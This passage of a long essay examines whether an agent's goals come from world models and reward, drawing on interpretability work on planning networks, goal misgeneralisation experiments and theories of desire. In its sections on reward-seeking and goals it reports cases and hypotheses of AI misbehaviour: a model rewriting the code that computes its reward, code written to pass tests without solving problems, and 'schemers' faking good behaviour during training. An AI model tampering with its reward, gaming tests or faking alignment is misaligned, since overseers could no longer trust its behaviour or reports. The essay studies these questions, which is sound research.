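The extension to hidden states, which Cifuentes calls "somewhat counterintuitive", applies even to a robot whose sensors give the same reading everywhere. Such a robot can satisfy the observer's goals by wandering at random until it has tried the door 25 times, and it needs to know only which signal to give first. It needs to know this only because the goals refer to the real door. If they referred to the robot's sensor readings, it could achieve all of them perfectly and know nothing about the building. Cifuentes adds that the result might fail if slow success counted for less than quick success, because wandering at random would then no longer be the best policy. This is a serious gap, because planning in reinforcement learning normally discounts for delay.

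Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, doubt that agents like the one in the theorem exist. They proved that if an agent is less than optimal and its choices depend only on its goal and present state, then for any failure rate below 1, some goal is deep enough to make the agent exceed it. Richens and colleagues' estimate becomes exact as the depth grows without limit, but of these agents, only an optimal one could stay within a fixed failure rate below 1 at every depth. The proof does not cover agents that also use their history.

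Real agents, in Lu and colleagues' view, know some parts of the world well and others badly. A program that shops online may depend on a few steps such as logging in and submitting the order, and a completely wrong picture of everything else may never hurt it. They therefore looked for guarantees about one transition at a time. If an agent keeps to the failure rate $\delta$ on a set of goals that isolates one transition, the error for that transition is at most

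$$\frac{1}{2(n+1)(1-2\delta)}+\frac{\delta}{1-2\delta}\,P(1-P)$$

With $P$ at 0.5, $\delta$ at 0.1 and $n$ at 51, the bound is about 0.043. Deeper goals shrink only the first term, so for this failure rate the bound never falls below about 0.031. Before certifying that the agent has a transition right, the method checks the true probability against a range calculated from the agent's choices, so whoever runs it must already know that probability. This means the method can be used to audit an agent only in a known environment, not to learn about an unknown one.

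The mechanism claim is compatible with a fragmentary world model, since the woman on the canal path can be wrong about the rest of the town. But it requires that she use her predictions about the routes, and none of these theorems is relevant to whether she does.

### Planning that nobody built in

Researchers test whether a trained network uses predictions by examining its internal activity. They usually start with a *probe*, a simple program for reading some fact, such as a future move, from that activity. A successful probe shows that the information is there. The researchers then change the activity and check whether the behaviour changes to match. If it does, the label "model-free" may describe only how engineers trained the network, and strong play by a model-free program would not by itself count against the mechanism claim.

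*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small grid with walls. The player can't pull boxes, so a careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The network learned by model-free training over 250 million moves, without being given a world model or a search procedure. It processes the board three times before each move. Networks of this type outperform MuZero at Sokoban, and they solve more puzzles when the experimenters make them wait before the first move, as one would expect if they plan.

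Bush and colleagues trained probes to predict, for every square, the direction from which the player would next step onto it and the direction in which a box would next leave it. The probes could also predict "never". They were far more accurate when given the network's activity than when given the board itself. Each had only 160 adjustable numbers, so the probes are unlikely to have computed the answers themselves. Across the whole board, the predictions looked like a plan, with connected paths that led boxes to targets.

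The network built several paths at once, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. In some puzzles it started on a direct route that turned out to be blocked and replaced it with a longer one. When Bush and colleagues forced the player to stand still for five moves, which gave the network 15 extra passes over the board, the probes predicted its later behaviour more and more accurately.

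Next, they altered the plan in puzzles they had built with a short and a long solution. They changed the network's activity for certain squares so that it represented "never" along the short route and pointed the player down the long one. If the network used this activity to choose its moves, it should have taken the long route. It did so in 90 to 99 per cent of 200 puzzles, depending on which of its three layers they altered. With random changes of similar size, it took the long route in 28 to 34 per cent. When they changed the planned path of a box instead of the player's, the change worked in 56 to 81 per cent of cases, compared with 4 to 32 per cent for random changes.

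This is good evidence that the network forms plans and follows them. The evidence that it *evaluates* them is thinner, because it is mainly examples of the network abandoning a bad route. The experiments also changed where the network was going to go, whereas a more direct test of the mechanism claim would change its prediction of what a push will do, leave its plan alone, and see whether it then chooses differently. The changes to the boxes' paths come closest, since the path of a box is a consequence of pushing it. The network's structure also helped, because each part of its memory corresponds to a square of the grid. Bush and colleagues report signs of planning in a different kind of network and in a simple version of Pac-Man, but leave open whether an ordinary network can learn to plan in an ordinary environment.

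In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, also from 2025, Taufeeque and colleagues studied a Sokoban network of the same type in more detail. They found that the connections that extend a planned path from one square to the next encode how each move changes a position. This is part of a world model in the strict sense, and the network learned it from reward alone. When a path runs into a wall, a negative signal travels back along it and erases its last steps, which lets another path replace it. This partly explains how the network rejects bad routes, but the account covers only part of one network that plays one game.

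An earlier case came from chess. In 2024, Jenner and colleagues studied the network of Leela Chess Zero, a strong chess program, as it chose moves without its usual search. In puzzles with one clearly best line of play, a probe could read the best move two turns ahead from the network's activity with 92 per cent accuracy. They then replaced the activity for a single square with activity from a slightly different position. This disturbed the program's choice of its present move much more when the square was the one where its later move would end than when it was most other squares. So the later move influenced the earlier one. Bush and colleagues point out, however, that this is evidence of looking ahead and not of a wider ability to plan. The network may follow one promising line without comparing it with others. Leela's network, like AlphaZero's, had also learned from the results of search,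 so it had a planner to copy.

Language models have no separate place to lay out a plan, though *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) treats them as implicit world models. In 2025, researchers at the AI company Anthropic studied how its model Claude 3.5 Haiku writes a rhyming couplet. The first line ended in "grab it". The researchers found that before the model wrote any of the second line, its internal activity already represented "rabbit" and "habit", two possible rhymes. Normally the second line ended in "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed the activity for that word, the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". When they added activity for "green", it wrote a line that led up to "green" and did not rhyme.

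The last word therefore worked much like the temporary target of the two-level robot arm, because the model selected it first and then selected the words before it to fit. It is less clear whether the model had compared "rabbit" with "habit" by predicting how each line would turn out. The researchers also traced these steps in a simplified copy of the network that reproduces only part of its computation, so they may have missed other routes to the same rhyme.

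Other models may write the same couplet without any such target. In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, also from 2025, Nainani and colleagues set stricter conditions for planning. The activity for a future word had to exist in advance and influence the words leading up to it. They found that Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, improvised on the rhyming task, reaching the end of the line without having settled on a rhyme. When writing code, the same model switched between planning and improvising on similar problems, sometimes from one piece of text to the next.

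## Does training on reward give a system a goal, and which one?

The Sokoban network makes plans that put boxes on targets, and its designers rewarded it for doing that. This training could have given the network the goal of solving puzzles. It could also have produced a network that pursues the reward signal itself and solves puzzles only to get it, or one with a large collection of habits for dealing with boxes and walls but no overall aim. All three kinds of network could make the same moves in the training puzzles. According to the origin claim, past reward fixed what an agent values, so it matters which of these values, if any, the agent ended up with.

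### Where the credit goes

After a reward, a learning algorithm has to adjust some of the agent's internal states or choices and leave others alone. Engineers call this step *credit assignment*. Suppose the parcel robot's operator now awards the 10 points by hand, pressing a button whenever she sees a delivery. The robot can detect two things, a delivered parcel and a pressed button. It gives each a weight $w$ and predicts reward by adding up the weights of whatever is present. Rescorla and Wagner proposed a rule of this kind for animal learning in 1972:

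$$\Delta w_i=\alpha\Big(r-\sum_j w_jx_j\Big)x_i$$

Here $x_i$ is 1 if thing $i$ is present and 0 if it isn't, $r$ is the reward and $\alpha$ is the learning rate. The term in brackets is the reward prediction error.

If the robot detects both things from the start, their weights rise together and settle at 5 each. If it learns about deliveries first and notices the button only later, the weight for deliveries is already 10, which leaves no error to correct, so the weight for the button stays at 0. This is the blocking effect that Sharpe and colleagues used in their dopamine experiment. The rewards are the same in both cases, but the robot values the button only in the first. So what an agent comes to value depends not only on its rewards but also on what it could represent and when.

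The second robot's indifference to the button might not last. Suppose the operator sometimes forgets to press it. Some deliveries then bring no reward, so their weight falls, and the button gains weight each time she presses it. In the end the button has the full 10 and deliveries have 0, because only the button always predicts reward. The reward signal, or whatever comes just before it, always has this advantage over other things that go with reward. But the advantage matters only if the agent can represent the signal, is still learning, and meets cases where the signal and those other things don't occur together.

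### A planner whose desires are edited

In *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* (2021), Steven Byrnes divides a model-based agent into a planner with desires and a simple process, which he calls a demon, that edits those desires. The process compares how much the planner desired an event with the reward that followed. If the planner gave the event 10 points and the reward is −5, the process lowers the desire. It doesn't understand the world or what the desires are about, so it must use a crude rule, such as adjusting the desire for whatever the planner is thinking about at that moment.

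Byrnes's later writing, which he revised in 2026, illustrates this with prinsesstårta, a Swedish cake. When he first eats some, inborn circuits in his hypothalamus and brainstem respond to the sweetness with a reward. His brain attaches value to his current thought, of eating this cake. Later, a plan to get another slice appeals to him because it includes that thought. He now has a goal about prinsesstårta, although the circuits that produced the reward have no concept of it. Those circuits can also change the plan's appeal immediately. If he feels sick, even planning to eat cake becomes unpleasant, much as a lack of salt made the salt lever attractive to Robinson and Berridge's rats.

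The same process can turn a means into an end. At first, Byrnes took out his phone because he wanted to check Twitter. After a while, taking it out acquired value of its own, and he would do it without knowing why.

In this picture the planner pursues cake or Twitter and usually not reward. Pursuing the reward signal directly is called *wireheading*, after experiments in which rats pressed a lever to stimulate their own brains through a wire. To want reward, an agent needs a concept of its own reward, and the editing process has to attach value to that concept. This can happen if the agent is thinking about reward when reward arrives. But if credit goes mainly to whatever came just before the reward, the signal arrives too late to get much of it. Earlier desires may also block the desire for reward. A child learns that sweets predict a reward long before learning that certain brain signals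 predict it too, and by then there may be no prediction error left to correct. Byrnes also suggests that the brain may assign credit more readily to simple sensory features than to abstract ideas. He thinks nearly everyone wants to feel good, other things being equal, but almost nobody wants only that.

### Does the trained agent want reward?

Alex Turner made a more sweeping case in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). By a "reward optimizer" he means an agent that reliably prefers getting the reward without finishing the task to finishing the task without the reward. He argued that training would not generally produce such agents. The essay concerns *policy-gradient* methods, which in their simplest form change a network's adjustable numbers $\theta$ after each action:

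$$\theta\leftarrow\theta+\alpha R\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)$$

The policy takes action $a$ in situation $s$ with probability $\pi_\theta(a\mid s)$, and the gradient $\nabla_\theta$ gives the direction of change that makes $a$ more likely. The reward that followed, $R$, scales the change, and a negative $R$ reverses it. The formula doesn't require the network to represent reward.

Turner describes someone on the way to get pizza with friends, thinking that the evening will be fun and that the shop is nearby. The first bite produces a reward, which strengthens the thoughts that led to it. Thoughts about reward get stronger only if the person was having them. Turner anticipates being asked why a robot that clears up rubbish wouldn't think about reward early in training, and asks in return why a robot working in a blue room wouldn't think about blue walls.

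Training selects agents that get a lot of reward, but Turner argues that it selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If an agent is rewarded only for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training also selects for reaching red objects. It therefore doesn't follow that training must produce agents that seek reward, although many people assume it does. Similarly, evolution selected for reproductive success, yet people want other things. The argument doesn't show that agents will *not* seek reward, because training selects for seeking reward too.

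In 2023 Turner added a note limiting the essay to model-free policy-gradient methods. Seth Herd, who has researched dopamine and decision-making, argues in *When is reward ever the optimization target* that the essay therefore doesn't cover people or any other very capable agent. He thinks an agent that chooses by estimating its future rewards will pursue reward, and will do so more strictly as its estimates improve. Most people say they would refuse to enter Robert Nozick's experience machine, an imaginary device that simulates a life of wonderful experiences. Herd thinks they are pursuing reward badly, because they imagine the suffering of the family they would leave behind so vividly that it outweighs all the rewards they fail to imagine. If so, people who reason better should be more willing to enter, which could be tested by asking them.

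Herd's argument depends on whether a system chooses plans by the reward its world model predicts or by values learned from past rewards. Suppose the parcel robot reads in a manual that the operator's button awards points, and its world model now predicts that pressing the button will produce 10 points. If the robot scores plans by that prediction, it will press the button the first time it gets the chance. If it scores them by learned values, the manual may make no difference until it has tried the button. People become addicted to cocaine by taking it, not by reading about it. Byrnes says he knows cocaine would cause very intense feelings but, never having taken it, finds the idea mostly neutral.

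Turner and the writer Gwern Branwen have disagreed about AlphaZero on similar grounds. Branwen argues that a deep enough search corrects the network's learned values, because it reaches the ends of games, where the rules determine who has won. Go programs of this type give up territory when they are ahead to make winning more certain, since their reward depends on winning and not on the margin, which is good evidence that they aren't pursuing territory. But AlphaZero's model contains only board positions, so it can't plan to change the number in the computer's memory that records its reward. It pursues the outcome that earns reward, and whether that counts as "pursuing reward" is partly a matter of definition. *Two notions of a goal* similarly distinguishes a state that an agent aims for from a measure of success that shapes the agent. Only the first still operates once engineers stop training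 a network, while both operate together in people because they never stop learning.

Language models complicate Turner's argument because they are trained on text about reward before reinforcement learning begins. Turner now accepts that reinforcement learning could strengthen existing thoughts about reward, and he considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022. He also warns against inferring reward-seeking from cheating. If a model writes code that passes the tests without solving the problem, its goal may be to pass the tests or to get the reward for passing them. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic trained a model on a series of exploitable tasks, then gave it a chance to rewrite the code that computed its reward. It did so in well under 1 per cent of trials.

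### Coins, keys and coloured spheres

From the designers' point of view, an agent that goes for the button has learned the wrong goal from correct rewards. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) therefore treats tampering with reward as a kind of *goal misgeneralisation*, in which an agent remains capable in a new situation but pursues a goal that only appeared to be the right one in training. The first demonstrations used small networks playing simple games. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on CoinRun, a game in which the player avoids enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward was 10 points for reaching the coin, which in training was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agents still got past the obstacles but mostly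 ignored the coin and ran to the end.

*CoinRun* (2023) reports a replication in which the trained agent got the coin in 59.13 per cent of levels, compared with 55.50 per cent for a baseline agent. This small difference may only mean that the trained agent was better at staying alive, since a player that ignores the coin will often run into it by accident.

In another test, a network learned to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze. When it was then given a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, it went for the gem in 89 per cent of 102 trials. It is hard to call this a mistake, since its rewards had never distinguished colour from shape.

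In one of these experiments, a subgoal became a goal. The agent needed keys to open chests and earned reward only for opening chests. During training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth picking up. Langosco and colleagues then gave the agent twice as many keys as chests. It still tended to collect all the keys before it opened the remaining chests, even though half the keys were useless. This resembles Byrnes's example of his phone. The parcel robot's planner would not collect the useless keys, because it recalculates a key's value from what the key leads to.

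Like DreamerV3, the CoinRun agent had an actor and a critic. Langosco and colleagues found that the actor had learned to move right while the critic had attached value to a location, so the agent did not have one consistent goal, even a wrong one. In 2023, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues looked inside a similar maze-solving network and concluded that it pursued several goals, depending on the context. Eleven parts of the network tracked the position of the cheese that the agent had been trained to reach, and the researchers could partly redirect the agent by changing the activity of those parts.

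*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment that bears on whether agents pursue the reward signal. An agent had to visit coloured spheres in an order that it didn't know at the start. In training, it shared the environment with an expert that visited them in the correct order, and it learned to follow the expert. The researchers then replaced the expert with one that always took a wrong order. The agent still followed and kept losing points, although its past reward was one of its inputs. An agent that pursued reward, and could tell from that input that it was losing points, would have stopped following.

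The same paper describes an agent that collected apples, worth 1 point each, while monsters chased it. A collision lost the agent a point unless it was carrying a shield, which the collision used up. Picking up a shield earned no reward. One version trained on games of 25 steps, when monsters were nearly always around. In games of 200 steps, it kept collecting shields after the monsters had gone, and it got fewer apples than an agent trained on long games. Training on games of 100 steps was enough to solve the problem.

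These results don't show that the networks contained goals. Shah and colleagues count a system as having a goal if its behaviour can be viewed as performing some task well, and they say it needs no inner representation of the goal. In one of their examples, they showed the language model Gopher ten dialogues in which it had to ask for two unknown numbers before doing a sum. Given 6 + 2, it asked, "What's 6?" They describe its goal as asking at least one question before answering, which attributes a lot to a system that was copying a pattern.

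More varied training can help. Langosco and colleagues found that moving the coin in just 2 per cent of CoinRun's training levels greatly improved the agents' behaviour. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proposes a more systematic remedy, which is to train an agent to keep its largest expected *regret* small. Regret is the gap between what an agent earns and the most it could have earned. If the coin is moved in one level out of a hundred, an agent that always runs right can still collect 99 per cent of the available reward, so training on average reward hardly penalises it. An agent trained on its largest expected regret can't ignore the rare level, because running right earns nothing there. The paper proves that approximately minimising this regret rules out goal misgeneralisation, whereas approximately maximising average reward does not. In simple grid worlds,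 existing regret-based methods were more robust, though they didn't always find the policy that the theory requires. No such method can help if training never includes a situation in which the two goals lead to different behaviour.

*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) points out that if a planner has learned a biased model of reward, improving its predictions of the world can make it better at pursuing the wrong thing.

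Researchers still can't tell from a large language model's good behaviour in training what motivates it. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, started from this problem in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (December 2025). A follow-up, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* (2026), describes three kinds of motivation that training could favour. "Fitness-seekers" want reward, or something close to it, such as influence once the system is in use. "Kludges" combine motives that happened to earn reward, such as flattering the user. "Schemers" have an almost arbitrary long-term goal and behave well in training because that helps them achieve it. Schemers are a particular problem for the origin claim, because training would have preserved a schemer's goal by rewarding its good behaviour, but those rewards wouldn't explain why it had that goal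 rather than another.

### One goal or many habits

Most of these descriptions assume that a trained system has a definite goal. Joe Carlsmith questions this assumption in *Scheming AIs* (2023), a report on whether AI systems might fake good behaviour during training. He distinguishes "clean" from "messy" goal-directedness. In a clean system, the goal is separate from the world model and the reasoning that serve it, so changing the goal would direct the same abilities at something else. The robots that plan towards a goal image come close to this. In a messy system, goal-directed behaviour comes from a tangle of habits, impulses and local rules, with no clear line between the system's abilities and its values.

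People seem to be somewhere in between. They can work out how to do a new task, but they also take a biscuit because they happen to walk past the jar. Carlsmith imagines two people working on a factory farm. Fred loves the work for its own sake, while Bob cares deeply about animals and wants the wages to give to animal charities. Even if they are equally strong and clever, Fred will probably do the job better, because Bob's compassion slows and distracts him. Bob can't simply use the same abilities as Fred to pursue his own goal of earning money.

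A messy system can still do well. A bond trader with good instincts may beat one who reasons out every trade, as long as both stay in the bond market. Carlsmith expects that pressure to act quickly in familiar conditions will favour such instincts, while pressure to cope with varied conditions will favour explicit reasoning about means and ends.

He also sets out a more sceptical position, that high reward in training shows only that the network is a policy that earns high reward in training. The network may act competently elsewhere, but a sceptic doesn't predict that its actions there will serve any single goal. The CoinRun agent is a partial answer to the sceptic, because we can correctly predict that it will run to the right in new levels. But that prediction is about a direction of movement, and an observer could make it without attributing a goal to the agent.

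### Desires that reward never taught

Some philosophers define desire or purpose in terms of reward learning. An alchemist who wants the philosopher's stone for its own sake is a hard case for them, because neither he nor anyone else has ever received a reward from it.

In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), Fred Dretske argued that an internal state causes one movement rather than another because learning has linked it to that movement, based on what the movement led to in the past. A thirsty rat presses a lever because pressing it when thirsty has led to water before. On his account, a basic desire is for whatever outcome is reinforcing when the animal is in that state. He also allowed for derived desires, which come from beliefs about how to satisfy basic ones, such as an alchemist's desire for the philosopher's stone as a means of making gold. If the alchemist wants the stone for its own sake,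 Dretske has to say that he really wants something else, such as the excitement of the search, or that he is mistaken about having the desire. Inborn behaviour raises a similar problem. In Dretske's view, a newborn that turns towards warmth by instinct isn't yet doing so for a reason, because nothing in its own past has given the movement a purpose.

Timothy Schroeder argued in *Three Faces of Desire* (2004) that the essence of desire is reward, rather than the tendency to act or to feel pleasure with which desire has usually been identified. To desire something for its own sake is, roughly, to be organised so that representing it as the case tends to produce a reward signal, which then drives learning. Someone can have such a desire even if the signal has never occurred. The alchemist wants the stone for its own sake if a false report that someone had found it would set off his reward system,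 and not just because he expected gold or praise. The theory also allows for inborn desires. But it doesn't support the origin claim, because on this account the desire explains why something is rewarding, not the other way round. Schroeder and Nomy Arpaly defended the theory again in *In Praise of Desire* (2014).

Schroeder's theory has an odd result for the CoinRun agent. After training, reaching the end of a level no longer changes anything in the network, so it seems to follow that the agent wants nothing, however skilfully it gets there. If the code that computed the rewards is still running and counts as part of the agent, the agent may want the coin it is running past. The same problem could arise for a person. Suppose an injury destroyed a woman's ability to learn from reward but not her ability to plan, and she still crossed town every week to visit her daughter. Schroeder could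 predict that such an injury would also damage her motivation, as the loss of dopamine neurons does in Parkinson's disease. That may well be true of human brains, but it doesn't show that someone who lost only the ability to learn would stop wanting to see her daughter.

Patrick Butlin's "Machine Learning, Functions and Goals" (2022) also appeals to past learning, and applies the idea to machines. Butlin argues that Dretske's conditions are too easy to meet, because a network that learns to label photographs meets them. Such a network learns which output is best for each input. A network trained by reinforcement learning also learns to exploit the effects of its outputs on what it will encounter next, as when a Sokoban player walks round a box so that it can push the box later. Butlin holds that this makes it an agent. The CoinRun network is still an agent after training, because its moves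 keep the functions they acquired then. But if those functions determine its goal, the goal is ambiguous between the coin and the end of the level, because every success in training involved both. The alchemist's desire for the stone has no function of this kind, because neither the stone nor any result of having it ever reinforced what he does.

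## Does the account already assume a goal when it assumes a reward?

Dretske, Schroeder and Butlin all explain what an agent wants or aims at partly by what rewards it. That leaves open why one thing rewards it and another doesn't. The parcel robot's world model predicts that the key leads to a delivery nine times in ten. It could predict just as accurately that dropping the parcel in the canal leads to a wet parcel. Only the 10 points make the robot prefer the delivery. A critic can say that those points are the robot's goal written as a number, so the proposal explains how the robot pursues a goal but not what it is to have one. The objection has six steps:

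1. A world model predicts what follows from each action but does not rank the results.
2. An agent with a goal ranks some results above others and acts on the ranking.
3. So the ranking must come from something other than the world model.
4. In the proposed reduction, it comes from reward or from values learned from reward.
5. Whatever ranks results and thereby directs an agent's actions is its goal.
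6. So the proposal assumes a goal under another name.

The first premise holds even for MuZero, whose model predicts reward as well as the consequences of a move, because a program could use the same predictions to pick the worst move. Supporters of active inference, who represent preferences as predictions, reject this premise altogether.

The fifth premise is weaker. H2O does everything water does, which is why the reduction of water succeeded, so the fact that reward does everything a goal does can't by itself count against the account. A coin-sorting machine also ranks coins by size and acts on the ranking, but few people would say it has a goal. The critic needs a different premise, that nobody can say what makes something a reward without mentioning a goal.

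### Can reward express every goal?

Defenders sometimes reply that reward is general enough to capture every goal. Richard Sutton's *reward hypothesis* holds that everything we mean by goals and purposes "can be well thought of as" maximising the expected total of a single number that the agent receives. Taha dates the hypothesis to 2004 in *Unraveling the reward hypothesis*.

In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) claim separately that pursuing a single numerical reward in a rich environment could produce all the abilities we associate with intelligence. A squirrel that only minimises its hunger has to recognise good nuts, remember where it hid them and perhaps bluff to protect them from thieves. A kitchen robot that maximises cleanliness also needs perception and memory, and they expect many other rewards to produce similar abilities. If they are right, reward explains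 why an agent becomes intelligent in pursuing its goal, but not why it has that goal. They also define reward as a measurement of "progress towards a goal", so their definition already refers to a goal, as the critic suspected. In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2022) dispute that a single number is sufficient.

The reward hypothesis is trivially true if a goal is just a fixed way of behaving. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, point out that any fixed policy maximises a reward of +1 for each action it prescribes and −1 for every other action. Similarly, we could say that James's iron filings maximise a reward for pressing against the card. We therefore learn very little about what produces a behaviour by writing down a reward that fits it.

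Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, made the hypothesis more demanding. They treat a goal as a set of preferences between histories, which are sequences of observations and actions, and between gambles over histories. They proved that a reward that depends only on the latest step can represent these preferences exactly when they meet five conditions. Four are standard in decision theory. The agent must be able to compare any two options, its preferences must not run in a circle, mixing two options with the same third option must not reverse its preference between them, and there must be a break-even gamble between a better and a worse option. The fifth condition concerns time, and together with the others it yields

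$$u(t\cdot h)=r(t)+\gamma(t)\,u(h)$$

Here $u(h)$ is how good the history $h$ is, and $t\cdot h$ is $h$ with the step $t$ added at the beginning. The reward for that step is $r(t)$, and $\gamma(t)$ is a discount that may vary by step. An early step can add to the total and make later events matter less, but it can't reverse the agent's ranking of what might come next.

Some ordinary goals fail these conditions. A person may be unable to compare justice with mercy, and *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) stresses that reward can't represent goals that involve such incomparable options. Bowling and colleagues also show that a goal with a limit attached can break the rule about mixing. Suppose the parcel robot's operator wants as many deliveries as possible, provided the robot scratches the walls no more than once a day on average. She prefers a careful routine with five deliveries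 and no scratches to a fast one with eight deliveries and two scratches. If she tosses a coin each morning to decide whether the robot works, the fast routine averages four deliveries and one scratch. That is within the limit, so she now prefers it to the careful routine, which averages two and a half deliveries. Her preference has reversed, although the coin toss adds the same chance of a day off to both routines. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) examines other difficult cases, including risk-sensitive goals and goals about what an agent could do as well as what it does.

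A very simple task can also be impossible to express with a *Markov reward*, which depends on the current step and not on what happened earlier. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) give an example in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* with two states and two actions, where the agent must choose each action in exactly one state. Suppose the parcel robot can travel between the depot and the flat by a north or a south corridor. The operator wants it to go out by one corridor and come back by the other, but she doesn't mind which it uses first. Let $a$ and $b$ be the rewards for going out by the north and south corridors, and $c$ and $d$ the rewards for coming back by them.

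| Way out | Way back | Value of the round trip | Acceptable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | South | $a+\gamma d$ | Yes |
| South | North | $b+\gamma c$ | Yes |
| North | North | $a+\gamma c$ | No |
| South | South | $b+\gamma d$ | No |

The values of the two acceptable trips add up to $a+b+\gamma(c+d)$, and so do the values of the two unacceptable ones. The acceptable trips therefore can't both be worth more than the unacceptable ones, whatever rewards she chooses. Abel and colleagues also generated tasks at random in small environments, usually with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting they tried, some of the tasks could not be expressed with reward.

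The operator can solve her problem by making the robot record which corridor it took on the way out and rewarding it for returning by the other one. Bowling and colleagues report that Abel and others later showed how adding to the state in this way handles such cases. A single number is therefore adequate as the reward once the robot has the right description of its situation. But the operator knew what the robot should record only because she knew what she wanted.

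Abel and colleagues distinguish defining a task from conveying it to a learner, and they suggest that reward is a way of conveying it. Bowling and colleagues likewise start with preferences and construct the reward from them. If the reward may depend on the whole history, the four standard conditions on preferences are enough for such a reward to exist, because the reward for each step can be the amount by which it improves the history according to the agent's existing preferences. The critic can accept all of this, since if reward were another name for a goal, we would expect every goal to be expressible as a reward.

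### Reward from bodily need

A better reply would say where reward comes from without mentioning goals. Nobody assigns points to an animal, so it has to work out for itself what a sensation such as the taste of an apple is worth. Juechems and Summerfield, in *Where does value come from?*, call this the "reward paradox". Homeostatic reinforcement learning, which Keramati and Gutkin set out in 2014, avoids the paradox by calculating reward from the state of the body:

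$$D(H_t)=\Big(\sum_i |h_i^*-h_{i,t}|^n\Big)^{1/m}\qquad r_t=D(H_t)-D(H_{t+1})$$

Here $h_{i,t}$ is the current level of something the body regulates, such as water or temperature, and $h_i^*$ is its *set point*, the level the body tends to restore. The drive $D$ measures how far the whole body, $H_t$, is from its set points. An outcome's reward is how much it reduces that distance. The exponents $n$ and $m$ determine how heavily large shortages count.

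Suppose $n$ is 2 and $m$ is 1, and an animal is 4 units short of water and 3 units short of food. Its drive is 16 + 9 = 25. A unit of water lowers the drive to 18, for a reward of 7, while a unit of food lowers it only to 20, for a reward of 5, so the animal drinks first. If it keeps drinking, the next three units of water bring rewards of 5, 3 and 1. A fifth unit brings a reward of −1 because it takes the animal past its set point. The same arithmetic explains why the woman stops after one coffee, if we assume she has a set point for caffeine.

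With a discount $\gamma$ below 1, the total of all future rewards is

$$\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t r_t=D(H_0)-(1-\gamma)\sum_{t\ge 1}\gamma^{t-1}D(H_t)$$

The animal can't change its starting drive, $D(H_0)$. To maximise its total reward, it therefore has to keep the later drives as small as possible, giving more weight to the near future. Keramati and Gutkin proved this equivalence to show that seeking reward and keeping the body stable are the same problem. But a critic can use the same proof to argue that if maximising reward just means staying near the set points, then perhaps the set points are the goal.

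The defender can answer that a set point is only the level at which the body stops producing a correction. A physiologist could measure it without knowing what the animal wants, and the animal doesn't need to represent it. A thirsty rat wants water but knows nothing about the concentration of salt in its blood. Its goal of reaching the water depends on a set point, the present state of its body and a prediction of what drinking will do. The rat isn't aiming at any of these, so the explanation has not assumed the rat's goal.

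If a set point is a goal because the body corrects departures from it, as the critic might insist, then an ordinary working thermostat has a goal too. It has one because of negative feedback, as Rosenblueth and his co-authors thought, and not because of prediction or learning from reward. Whether or not a set point is a goal, the identity claim has a problem as stated, because an agent of this kind also needs set points, which neither prediction nor reward-driven updating provides.

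Natural selection can provide them. Animals whose bodies kept to a workable temperature left more descendants than those whose bodies didn't. Selection doesn't predict or aim at anything, so this explanation doesn't end in a goal. The explanation of the parcel robot's reward does, because its operator wants parcels delivered. Her wish explains how the 10 points got into the program, but the program would run the same way if a typing error had put them there. A goal in the history of a reward therefore doesn't undermine the reduction, as long as the reward can function without that goal.

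Many things that animals and people pursue have no obvious connection with bodily need. Juechems and Summerfield mention a kitten chasing string and a commuter finishing a crossword, and point out that a hamburger may be worth little to a committed vegetarian. Verschure, Pennartz and Pezzulo (2014), in *The why, what, where, when and how of goal-directed choice*, argue that an explanation of goal-directed behaviour must include where goals come from. In their theory, the brain builds abstract goals on top of bodily ones, so an animal that begins by needing nutrients can end up wanting dinner in a particular restaurant, or to become an expert on Byzantine culture.

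Juechems and Summerfield treat the targets that people adopt as learned set points for such things as financial stability, moral worth and professional status. The equation works as well for these as it does for water. But natural selection did not give anyone a set point for knowledge of Byzantium. If a scholar finds each new book rewarding because it brings her closer to that target, the reward can't explain how she acquired the target.

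### Goals that create their own rewards

People can apparently turn an arbitrary object into a reward by adopting it as a target. In an experiment that McDougle, Collins and colleagues published in 2022, participants learned by trial and error which choices were better. Sometimes they received points. At other times they saw unfamiliar images, and only the one they had been told to treat as the target meant success. They learned from the images as well, and the target images produced reward-like signals in the brain's dopamine circuits. The participants had no history of reward with these images that could explain the response.

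A defender of the origin claim can point to rewards the participants received before the experiment. They had agreed to follow instructions, and all their lives people had paid or praised them for doing so. Their world models could predict that getting the target counted as doing well, and the image would then gain value as the key does from the delivery. This may well be true, but what counted as a reward during the experiment still depended on which goal the participants had just adopted, so a theory of their learning can't take the reward as given.

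Davidson and colleagues (2025) model goals as programs that produce reward. They asked people to invent games in a simulated room full of objects, then translated each game into a short program that tracks the player's actions and awards points. A program might give a point for each ball the player throws into a bin from behind a line. Because the programs can keep track of earlier events, they could also express the round trip by two different corridors. The study shows that people can invent rich goals, but not that the brain stores goals in this form.

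The defender can say that a player adopts the goal of getting a ball into a bin because she expects it to be fun. But much of the fun depends on her trying to get the ball in, so that part of the reward would not exist unless she had the goal. This is not a vicious circle, because she predicts the fun before she adopts the goal and enjoys her successes afterwards. Those successes may then affect what she chooses to play next. The origin claim can hold in this form if older rewards explain why she wanted fun and expected this game to provide it.

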